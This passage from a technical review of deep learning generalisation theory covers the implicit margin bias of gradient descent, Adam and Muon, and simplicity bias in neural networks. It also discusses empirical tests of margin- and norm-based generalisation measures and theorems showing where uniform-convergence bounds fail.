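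Training can converge to a solution that doesn't maximise the margin, even in a network with only two ReLU units. Suppose the training examples are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), both with label +1. One unit's weights start out pointing straight up, so it responds to both examples. The other unit's weights point straight down, so it outputs zero on both, its gradient is zero and it never changes. Training lengthens only the first unit's weights, and the normalised margin tends to 0.5. If each unit pointed at one of the examples, the normalised margin would be 0.79. The first solution is a KKT point, but it isn't locally optimal, because giving the second unit a little weight in the right direction would raise the margin.

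Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained from random weights has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point that does not have the largest margin. In fully connected linear networks, the KKT point always has the largest margin. In two-layer ReLU networks, if every unit receives a non-zero input from every example, its margin is the largest among nearby solutions, though not necessarily overall. Even this weaker guarantee does not hold when units share weights, as they do in convolutional networks.

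The theorem also does not cover networks with offsets or residual connections, but experiments suggest the behaviour is more general. Ji and Telgarsky found that normalised margins on CIFAR-10 stabilised in a DenseNet, which has both, as well as in a homogeneous version of AlexNet. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a fixed learning rate (the size of each step), its normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still growing. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

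### Adam and Muon

Few large models are trained with plain gradient descent. The most common alternative is Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so that all weights move at similar speeds. Muon, a newer method, adjusts each weight matrix's update to stretch every direction equally. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not converge to the SVM solution on a small dataset, even after two million epochs.

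Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that these methods also converge to a KKT point of a margin problem, but one that measures the size of the weights differently. The size is the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon.

The classifier with the largest margin depends on how the size of the weights is measured. Take one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative example at (−2, −1). Gradient descent tends to weights in the ratio 2 to 1, which point at the positive example. But if size is measured by the largest weight alone, equal weights do better, because (1, 1) gives both examples a margin of 3 while (1, 0.5) gives 2.5.

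Gronich and Vardi tested the theory by training two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest margin relative to the length of the weight vector, Adam and a related method relative to the largest weight, and Muon relative to the largest spectral norm. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges, the learning rate decays and the network is smooth. The smoothness assumption excludes ordinary ReLU units, but the experiments gave the same pattern with them. The proof also omits a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier work that kept this constant found that Adam maximises the same margin as gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant.

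This complicates the margin explanation, because if networks trained with different methods all generalise, they cannot all be maximising the same margin. Gronich and Vardi leave open when the choice of method would improve predictions.

### Where a large margin and simplicity coincide

A KKT point can also be a complicated function, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a simple one. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved that in one case training ends with both the largest margin and the simplest function. Their networks have two layers and use *leaky ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and multiply negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. A hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes in their training data, and every positive example x has a matching negative example at −x.

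On such data, the network with the largest normalised margin computes a linear function. To see why a linear function can do at least as well as any other, take any network f and define

g(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2.

The function g is linear because a leaky ReLU unit's output at z minus its output at −z is always (1 + α)z. The margin of g on each example x is the average of f's margins on x and −x, so g's smallest margin is at least as large as f's. A network with twice as many units can compute g with weights of the same total length. Lyu and colleagues prove the stronger statement that every network with the largest margin computes a multiple of the SVM's linear function.

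The KKT theorem alone doesn't show that training reaches the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues give an example with ordinary ReLU units, positive examples at (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and negative examples at (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). A network with three active units has the same margin on all six points and satisfies the KKT conditions, but its decision boundary is bent and its normalised margin is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the linear solution. They found similar networks with leaky ReLU units.

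They therefore followed the whole of training, starting from very small random weights.

1. At first all the scores are close to zero, so every example has the same influence, however far it is from the boundary. Each unit's incoming weights turn towards the average of the examples (with the negative ones reversed) or towards the opposite of that average.
2. The units have now formed two groups, and within each group all the weights point the same way. However wide the network is, it behaves like a network with two units.
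3. As the weights grow, the closest examples begin to dominate, and the two groups turn towards the SVM direction and its opposite.

For a network with m units, the result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/2^(m−1), or at least 99.9% for 11 units. The exceptions are starting weights that put all the units in one group. The final function is simple in two of the senses above, since it is linear and uses a single direction of the input.

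Lyu and colleagues also compared networks with SVMs on data without the symmetry. They drew between 10 and 100 points at random in 50 dimensions, labelled them with a linear rule and trained a network with 100 hidden units. The network's test error was within about two percentage points of the SVM's at every dataset size. With 30 examples the SVM had an error of 17.6% and the network 15.6%, and with 100 examples both had 2.9%.

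### Where they come apart

The agreement depends on the symmetry. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any linearly separable dataset, adding three points can make the same kind of network converge to a linear classifier that does not have the largest possible margin.

All three points are positive and lie on the correct side of the original maximum-margin hyperplane. The first is very far from it in the perpendicular direction and dominates the average of the examples, so the units turn towards that direction early in training. The other two lie just beside the hyperplane, far out along it in opposite directions. The trained network is in effect a single leaky ReLU unit whose boundary is the original hyperplane, which almost touches the other two points. A network that used different units for these two points could bend its boundary much further from them, but by the time they dominate the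 gradient, all the units that matter point the same way.

The three extreme points are a convenient way to meet two broader conditions. The examples must point strongly in one direction on average, and those closest to the maximum-margin hyperplane must nearly all have the same label. Real data need not contain such extreme points, but an ordinary dataset with unbalanced classes could meet both conditions. When a dataset does, training from small weights finds the simple function rather than one with a larger margin.

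### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had found the same conflict in experiments on larger networks. They built datasets in which several features each predict the label, and measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A *linear* feature is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates them. In a *5-slab* feature, the two classes occupy five alternating intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds, and a 7-slab feature takes six.

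Their main synthetic dataset has 50 features, one linear and 49 that are 5-slab, mixed together by a random rotation. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network uses, the researchers replaced a feature's values with values from other randomly chosen examples, which breaks its connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

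Randomising the linear feature lowered the result to 0.5, while randomising the other 49 left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It also held with 249 complex features and one simple one, and in a dataset where the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the others were 7-slabs. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the researchers removed the simple one.

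An image dataset gave the same result. Images in one class had a handwritten zero above a CIFAR-10 car, and images in the other had a handwritten one above a CIFAR-10 truck. Four standard convolutional architectures, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random had no effect, even though one architecture could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the vehicle pictures alone.

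The margin here is the distance an input has to move before the prediction changes. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all d features would have a margin of order √d, because an attacker would need to change many features at once, whereas the margin of a classifier that uses one feature doesn't grow with d. With 50 features, the first margin would be about seven times the second, ignoring constants. Shah and colleagues confirmed that the networks were fragile by searching for one small disturbance that would change the predictions on many inputs. In the main dataset, 99.6% of the disturbance they found was in the linear feature, and in the image dataset 99.3% was in the digit.

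They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many features of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, and the test error is close to zero. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero beyond a fixed margin, so the results about ever-growing weights don't apply to it. Those results do apply to the logistic loss, but they don't contradict a preference for the linear feature, since a KKT point need not have the largest margin and finite training may stop well before the limit.

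These networks generalise perfectly to new data from the same source, though their margins are far smaller than they could have been. Here simplicity describes what training does better than margin does. But the preference for a simple feature can also raise the test error. Another dataset combined a noisy linear feature, which predicted only 95% of labels, with 7-slab features that predicted all of them. Fully connected networks still relied on the noisy feature. They reached 98.4% to 99.9% training accuracy, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the noisy feature gets wrong, but their test accuracy was only 94% to 95%. Trying many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

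On these datasets, averaging several networks or training on deliberately disturbed inputs did not make the networks use the complex features either. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens with natural data, where no one can list the features in advance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this limitation by giving a general definition of a feature for networks with one hidden layer and showing that these networks have the bias. The amount of data probably matters too, since Marty and colleagues found that networks shifted from using colour to using digit shape as the training set grew.

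### Networks that stop before fitting the data

All the results so far concern networks that fit every training example. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) describes a case in which an overparameterised network never fits them all, however long it trains, and predicts better as a result. The task is regression, which means predicting a number instead of a label. The target is a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the target. A network that fits every training example therefore has to fit the noise as well.

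They proved that, with n examples in d dimensions and very small starting weights, a two-layer ReLU network ends up close to the ordinary least-squares fit (the best linear fit to the training data) once n exceeds a constant times d³·ln d. This holds at any width, so even networks wide enough to fit the noise exactly converge to the nearly linear function, which is a local minimum of the training loss. The error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to d/n.

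The mechanism is the same as in the symmetric classification problem. While the weights are tiny, the units change direction much faster than they change length, and they turn towards a small number of directions that depend on the data. With few examples there can be many such directions, and their number grows exponentially with n when the inputs are all at right angles to each other, which requires n ≤ d. With many examples, the directions approach those that the true distribution would give, and for a linear target there are only two. The units gather around these two directions, so the network behaves like one with two units, which is too small to fit the noise.

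In an experiment with 5 input dimensions and 10,000 hidden units, the network stopped interpolating its training set at about 3,000 examples, when it still had about twenty times as many weights (60,000) as examples. With fewer examples, its test loss was much higher than that of least squares. With more, its training loss stayed well above zero and its test loss was close to the noise level. With 500 examples, 69% of the units pointed in clearly different directions from the least-squares solution (absolute cosine below 0.9), while with 5,000 examples, 91% were closely aligned with it.

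The proof needs restrictive assumptions, including that no input is nearly perpendicular to the true weight vector. The experiment dropped this assumption, and the remaining differences were small. A few units failed to align and later grew to fit individual points, which raised the test loss slightly above that of least squares. Further experiments with a more complex target, with a different type of unit and with Adam gave similar results.

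How far the finding extends is less clear. Boursier and Flammarion point to diffusion models, which generate images, and to language models that learn a task from examples in their input. Other researchers have seen large models of both kinds stop memorising once the training data are varied enough, but it is unknown whether early alignment is the cause. One rival explanation is that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes is unstable near solutions that interpolate. The result also doesn't cover the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained, which fitted even random labels. Interpolation is common in classification but much harder to reach in regression.

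## Experiments that test whether margin controls test error

Margin bounds place a lower upper limit on test error when the normalised margin is larger, and gradient descent tends to increase that margin. But the bounds are too loose to establish that a larger margin lowers the error, so researchers have turned to experiments. The simplest experiments train many networks and check whether those with larger margins have lower test error. However, a *hyperparameter*, a setting such as depth or learning rate chosen before training, could change both the margin and the test error, so the two could be correlated even if the margin had no effect. A stronger kind of experiment sets the margin directly and measures the test error.

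### Predicting the generalisation gap

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 756 image classifiers and tried to predict each one's generalisation gap from its margins on the training set. They measured margins at the input and at three hidden layers by estimating how far the input or the layer's output would have to move before the correct label's score tied with the highest other score. The estimate is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of the gradient of that difference. They then divided by the overall spread of the layer's outputs, so that rescaling a layer doesn't change the result.

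Five numbers summarised the distribution of margins at each layer: the median, the two quartiles and the ends of the range excluding outliers. This gave 20 numbers per network, and a linear regression on their logarithms predicted the generalisation gap.

| Networks | Number | Generalisation gap, points | Adjusted R² | R² on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
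| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

R² is the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for, and the adjusted version penalises using many inputs. On the first group, the 2017 spectrally normalised output margin, summarised in the same way, reached an adjusted R² of only 0.73. The hidden layers therefore contain information that isn't in the output margin.

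The regression fits very well, but this is less direct evidence for margin theory than it looks. The coefficients are fitted, so a larger margin at some layer can predict a larger generalisation gap. In one comparison of three networks, the hidden-layer margins grew with test accuracy while the input margins shrank slightly. Leaving out the normalisation lowered the adjusted R² only to 0.89, 0.82 and 0.95. Jiang and colleagues also trained each configuration two or three times, so most held-out networks probably had a near copy among the networks used for fitting. To get a wide range of gaps, they gave some networks a weight penalty so strong that those networks no longer fitted the training set.

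Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, trained 100 copies of one small convolutional network to tell cars from birds, changing only the scale of the random starting weights. Networks with larger normalised margins across the training set had lower test error, and so did those with fewer examples close to the smallest margin. They also found that, once a network had separated the classes, they could gradually drop all but the 200 CIFAR-10 training images with the smallest margins, out of 50,000, without hurting its test performance. We would expect this if the examples closest to the boundary determine it, as in an SVM. But the starting scale may affect test error in other ways, and the first experiment can't separate these from the effect of the margin.

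### Ranking forty measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to reduce this problem with a much larger study. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset of house numbers brought the number of networks above 10,000. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They computed 40 generalisation measures for each network.

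They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average over all pairs. A τ of 0.4 means that the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly, and a negative τ means that it orders more pairs wrongly than correctly.

A high τ can still be misleading. A measure based only on the network's depth and otherwise random would reach 0.36, because depth strongly affected the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, averaged the results for each hyperparameter, and then averaged across all seven. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this second test.

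| Measure | All pairs | One hyperparameter at a time | Depth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 |
| Product of spectral norms, divided by margin | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.91 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, divided by margin | −0.30 | 0.13 | −0.91 |
| The same, adjusted for depth | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Path norm, divided by margin | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
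| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap with random noise of about 2 points | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. The last row is included for comparison, since it starts from the right answer.

The spectral measures did worst, ranking networks in the wrong order for all seven hyperparameters, most strongly for depth. Deeper networks generalised better here, but their products of norms were larger. Dropout also narrowed the generalisation gap while the norms grew.

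Frobenius norms did better, though this depended on how the layers were combined. The depth-adjusted version takes the d-th root of the product and multiplies it by d, where d is the number of layers. It ranks networks of equal depth almost exactly as the plain product does. When depth varies, the rank correlation changes from −0.91 for the plain product to 0.88 for the adjusted version. Much of the success or failure of these measures therefore comes from how the formula treats depth.

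The margin itself made little difference. Dividing by it changed the one-at-a-time score from −0.48 to −0.46 for spectral norms and from 0.12 to 0.13 for the plain Frobenius product. The reciprocal of the raw margin scored 0.12 in the paper's main table and −0.12 in its appendix, so the direction of this weak link is uncertain. The experiment's design partly explains the result. The loss depends on the margins, so stopping every network at the same loss also makes their raw margins similar, and most of the variation in the normalised margin comes from the norms.

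Jiang and colleagues also ran a test meant to get closer to cause and effect. For each measure, they calculated how much knowing which of two networks has the higher value tells you about which has the larger generalisation gap, when you already know up to two of their hyperparameters. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they kept the lowest score over all choices of known hyperparameters. The raw margin scored 0.005, the spectral bound 0.036 and the sharpness measure 0.054. The spectral bound did comparatively well because the test ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order counts as informative. They described their method as only a small step towards establishing causes.

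### Success in every setting

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory is only as strong as its weakest result within the range of settings it claims to cover. An average can hide complete failures, since a measure that predicts the effect of a change correctly in 95 settings and wrongly in five has an average error of 5% but gets the effect backwards in those five.

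"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" compared 24 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. The researchers paired configurations that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples. They trained ten networks per configuration with different random seeds and counted how often each measure wrongly predicted which configuration in a pair would have the larger gap between training and test error. They dropped pairs whose difference in gaps was within the noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width, since widening networks that were already overparameterised barely changed the gap.

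Across 1.6 million such comparisons, every measure had at least one setting in which it was wrong for every random seed. Norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate. Most measures predicted the effect of the number of training examples well, but some Frobenius-norm bounds rose when shallow, narrow networks were trained on more data. On average, the path norm did well and the spectral measures did poorly, as in the earlier study.

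The worst case is a severe standard, because a measure that fails in one setting scores the same as one that fails in half of them. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the error that each measure stays below in 90% of settings. By this standard, some measures did well on the house numbers alone.

They used the SVM to explain why a valid bound can fail as a causal explanation. An SVM provably has low test error when its weight vector w is short. But scaling up w after training makes the bound worse without changing any prediction, so the length of w does not cause the low error. Both the short vector and the low error result from the classes being far apart. Normalising the margin removes the problem with scale, but the normalised margin still depends on the data and the training method. A bound can therefore work well for SVMs on ordinary data and fail when someone changes the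 margin by other means.

### Setting the margin by hand

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) controlled the normalised margin in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They define it as the ordinary margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and by the length of the input, with constant factors that bring typical values to a convenient scale. Their method controls each part of this ratio in turn.

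1. Rescale every training input to the same length. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the length is √784 = 28.
2. Choose a target margin α and train with the squared difference between the network's scores and α times the correct answer. For ten digits, the correct answer is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. When the loss reaches zero, the right digit scores α and the others score 0, so every training example has a margin of exactly α.
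3. After every training step, rescale each layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm.

When the inputs and weights have fixed norms, the normalised margin equals the target once the network fits the data. The recipe also loosely controls the spectrally normalised margin, since a matrix's spectral norm can't exceed its Frobenius norm or fall too far below it.

The first experiment revisited Bartlett and colleagues' 2017 comparison of true and random labels, which had found larger normalised margins for true labels. Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks with 5,000 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images. With the weights left free, and targets of 1 for true labels and 10 for random ones, the spectrally normalised margins were again larger for true labels. They then switched on the weight control and raised the target for random labels to 100. The network trained on random labels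 now had the larger spectrally normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels.

This is consistent with the 2017 theorem, but it shows how little the theorem guarantees here. The theorem also covers random labels, so it has to allow for a test error of 90% at the larger margins of the network trained on them. The network trained on true labels had smaller margins, so its guarantee was at least as weak, even though it misclassified only 19% of the test images.

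### Equal margins, different test accuracy

The next experiments compared *twin networks*, which have nearly the same normalised margins but come from different training procedures. For one pair, Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images with the same target margin. One twin was also trained on 1,000 extra images with random labels, called an *attack set*. Both twins fitted all their training images. Their margins on the 500 shared images were nearly the same, but the ordinary twin reached 81% test accuracy and the attacked twin reached 35%.

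A uniform convergence bound covers every network in the class, however it was trained, so it holds for the attacked twin even though that twin learned from different data. Applied to the 500 shared images, a bound based on the Frobenius-normalised margin gives both twins nearly the same guarantee.

In the other comparison, the researchers used only correct labels. They drew random weights for a seven-layer network, rescaled them to the fixed norm, and repeated this until a network classified five MNIST images correctly. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on those five images. The twins' margins differed by less than 0.01%. The researchers made 1,000 such pairs at each of several network widths, and at some widths the two kinds of network clearly differed in average test accuracy. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with CIFAR-10 pictures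 of dogs and ships. Since the norms were equal and the margins almost equal, the difference must come from how the weights were chosen.

### Margin in ordinary training

In other experiments the same researchers found that the margin did matter. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and varied the normalised margin in three ways. They changed the scale of the starting weights with a fixed target margin, then changed the target with free weights, then used the full recipe. In each case test accuracy rose and fell with the setting. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' final Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided. Earlier work had found that the starting scale can change a network's test accuracy from good to no better than chance, and this result suggests that the normalised margin accounts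 for most of that effect.

To explain why the margin matters here but not for the twins, Farhang and colleagues used the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks. Suppose that all weights start at scale σ in a network with L layers, and that you keep only the random functions that give every training example a margin of γ. For a new input, the outputs of these functions follow a normal distribution with

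mean γ·C₁ and variance σ^(2L)·C₂.

C₁ and C₂ depend on the new input and the training images, and C₁ also depends on the training labels, but neither depends on γ or σ. The ratio γ/σ^L plays the role of the normalised margin. When this ratio is small, random variation between functions outweighs what the labels imply about the new input.

For an input with C₁ = C₂ = 1, a randomly chosen function agrees with the sign of C₁ about 54% of the time at a normalised margin of 0.1, 84% of the time at 1, and almost always at 3. A larger margin therefore makes predictions agree with the sign of C₁ more often, but it cannot improve C₁ itself. If the training labels are random, C₁ is useless for new images, so no margin will help. This fits the first experiment, where the network trained with a target of 100 performed at chance.

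The model also predicts, unlike the usual margin bounds, that averaging the outputs of m functions has the same effect as multiplying the margin by √m, because averaging divides the variance by m. An average of 100 functions with a normalised margin of 0.1 should therefore do as well as one function with a margin of 1. Farhang and colleagues tested this on networks that classified digits as odd or even. Averages of many networks with small margins reached the same accuracy as single networks with large margins, and the curves closely resembled those of the Gaussian process.

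The ordinary-training result could have another explanation, because raising the target margin also changes how far the network has to move from its random initial function, which can change the kind of features it learns. The experiments establish that the ratio of margin to norms summarises these changes well on small networks and a small, easy dataset, but not that the margin affects test error separately from them.

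### Is a deliberately built network a fair counterexample?

The experiment trained a network on random labels with a target margin of 100, which nobody does for practical use. It also used a target margin of only 1 for the network trained on true labels, so it does not show that random labels allow larger margins than true labels do.

One constructed network is enough to refute the claim that a larger normalised margin means a lower test error for any two networks. The theorems behind that claim cover all networks, so excluding such counterexamples would need a new argument. For the narrower claim about networks that people actually train, the attack-set twin is weaker evidence, because most of the labels in its training set were wrong. Even so, both twins fit the 500 correctly labelled images with the same margin, and ordinary training finds the one with the lower test error. The margin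 cannot explain this, so the training method or the architecture must favour some functions over others with the same margin.

The sampled twins are harder to dismiss, because neither procedure was designed to produce a bad network. However, they had to fit only five images, since random weights almost never fit a larger set. Together, the experiments support only the claim that, among networks that learn from the same correctly labelled data by the same method, those with larger normalised margins tend to predict better.

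### Changing the optimiser

The relationship between path norm and test error seems to depend on the training method. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST with between 100 and 50,000 examples, changing only the optimiser or its learning rate. These changes hardly affected test error, but they greatly affected the path norm. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it stayed near 0.1 with no steady trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and 1,000,000 for small training sets, and it then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences.

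The measures also kept changing after the network had fitted the training set. With SGD, the path norm slowly declined, while with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 it grew about a hundredfold during training. In a third test, Zhang and Louis replaced more and more of the training labels with wrong ones. Whether the path norm rose or fell as they did this depended on Adam's learning rate, and changing the rate by a factor of ten reversed the direction.

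Part of the reason may be that gradient descent and Adam maximise different margins, as Gronich and Vardi showed, so no single normalisation suits both. Normalisation layers add a further problem, because they allow many of a network's weights to grow without changing any prediction. Zhang and Louis proved that, for networks with these layers, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives exactly the same function at every step as training with a suitable exponentially growing learning rate. The weights in the second run can become very large, and any measure that depends on their size grows with them.

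Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since optimisers change which function a network learns, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the test error stays about the same. They prefer the bound that Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis based on the probability of a function under random weights. In their tests, it again rose with the difficulty of the dataset and the noise in the labels. But this bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it gives the same value for every optimiser and can't explain why one training method generalises better than another.

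## Proofs of what generalisation bounds cannot do

Every measure in those experiments failed in some setting. Someone might still derive a better one, but several theorems limit how much better any bound of certain kinds could be, however carefully it is derived.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Test error falls as the training set grows, so a bound that explains it should fall too. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether norm-based bounds do. They trained five-layer fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped each run once 99% of training examples had a margin of at least 10.

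Test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, where n is the number of training examples. The 2017 spectrally normalised bound and its PAC-Bayes counterpart grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data would cut test error to about 30% of its original value and multiply the bounds by at least 6.6.

Both bounds divide by √n, so the norms in the numerator must together grow faster than √n. The product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance between the final and starting weights grew at least like n^0.4. Measuring distance from a better reference point would not help, because when the researchers trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate draws of data, the final weights were further apart the more data each network had.

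Choosing a larger margin level γ did not remove the growth. Nor is the growth just a result of the logistic-type loss, which keeps increasing the size of the weights for as long as training continues, because the weights' distance from their starting values also grew with the squared loss. But the bounds behaved better with larger batches, and Dziugaite and colleagues later found that most measures predicted the effect of more data well. So the bounds fail in this way in some training settings, including a very ordinary one. All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for every function in a class at once, and Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that it was the cause.

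### A classifier that fails on a copy of its training set

The main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32.

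Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds y·x to the weights for every training example. The signal parts of these terms all point the same way and add up to 2n·u. The noise parts point in unrelated directions, but their sum also remains in the weights.

For 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the table gives the margin y·f(x), split into its signal and noise parts. The ±1 is the typical size of the random variation.

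| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise multiplied by −1 | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier labels all its training examples correctly because each one overlaps with its own noise in the weights. A new example's noise is almost perpendicular to the weights, so the signal determines the predicted label, and the classifier mislabels only about one new example in 25,000. But if you flip the noise of every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier gets every one wrong.

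This flipped set makes uniform convergence vacuous:

1. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped set S′ is exactly as likely to come up as a training set as the original set S.
2. A uniform convergence guarantee may exclude an unlucky share of training sets, say a quarter. S is among the excluded sets at most a quarter of the time, and so is S′. For at least half of all draws, the guarantee therefore covers both.
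3. Because it covers S, the class must contain the classifier trained on S, even if we shrink the class to the classifiers that training actually produces.
4. Because it covers S′, it must limit the difference between this classifier's test error and its error on S′. The test error is about 0.004% and the error on S′ is 100%, so the bound is at least 99.99%.

One cannot exclude S′ for this classifier alone, because the excluded sets must be the same for the whole class. This makes the result stronger than Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, which did not rule out uniform convergence over only the functions SGD finds on real data. Here, the bound is vacuous even though every classifier in the reduced class has a tiny test error.

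Margin bounds give each classifier its own value, but that value must also hold on S′. In this example, the weights have length 6√n, so the normalised margin is about 6/√n. The main term of the Rademacher margin bound for linear classifiers, 2R/(γ√n), is about 1.9, however many examples there are.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The task was to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, a point lay on. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to do this, and its test error fell like 1/√n as the number of training examples n grew from 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified the whole set. Its decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres, but it bulged around each training point far enough to take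 in the nearest point of the other class. They conjecture that SGD in general finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training points.

The sphere result depends on the set-up. In a blog post for Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, Nagarajan and Kolter say that the network probably classifies the moved points correctly if the spheres are far apart, training stops early, or there is enough data. They add that they tested an ideal bound, which uses full knowledge of the data distribution. Actual bounds assume much less about the data, so irregularities in the decision boundary could make them loose even where the ideal bound works.

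They also note that the theorem doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It also doesn't contradict the non-vacuous bounds for compressed or noisy networks, because compression and noise may remove the irregularities. The classifier's error on S′ is higher than its test error, which is harmless in practice. A one-sided bound, which only prevents test error from exceeding training error, would work in these examples. But the existing tools all limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, even PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state in one-sided form.

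### One-sided bounds and the largest margin

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues extended the result to one-sided bounds in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022). They also had to assume that the same bound works when the signal is reversed, so that positive inputs become negative. This is reasonable, since whoever designs the bound doesn't know in advance which way the signal points.

In their linear problem, the signal part of an input has length 1 and the noise has a fixed length and a random direction. Suppose the squared length of the noise is four times the number of examples, and there are 1,000 times as many dimensions as examples. A classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1 on the training set. A classifier that only memorises the noise, by summing the noise parts with their labels as signs, has a margin of about 2. Combining the two in the ratio 1 to 2 gives the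 largest margin, √5 or about 2.24.

| Classifier | Margin, as a share of the largest possible | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and memorised noise, 1 to 2 | 100% | nearly all right |
| Memorised noise only | 89% | half right |
| Reversed signal and memorised noise, −1 to 2 | 60% | nearly all wrong |
| Signal only | 45% | all right |

The classifier in the third row is the maximum-margin classifier for a training set with the same noise and the opposite signal. It fits the original training set perfectly, so a one-sided bound that covers it must allow a test error of nearly 100%.

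The table also shows a limit of margin bounds. Suppose a bound has the form G/γ^p, where G doesn't depend on the classifier. The bound must be about 1 for the third classifier, so for the classifier with the largest margin it is at least 0.6^p. This is 60% if p = 1 and 36% if p = 2, although that classifier makes almost no mistakes.

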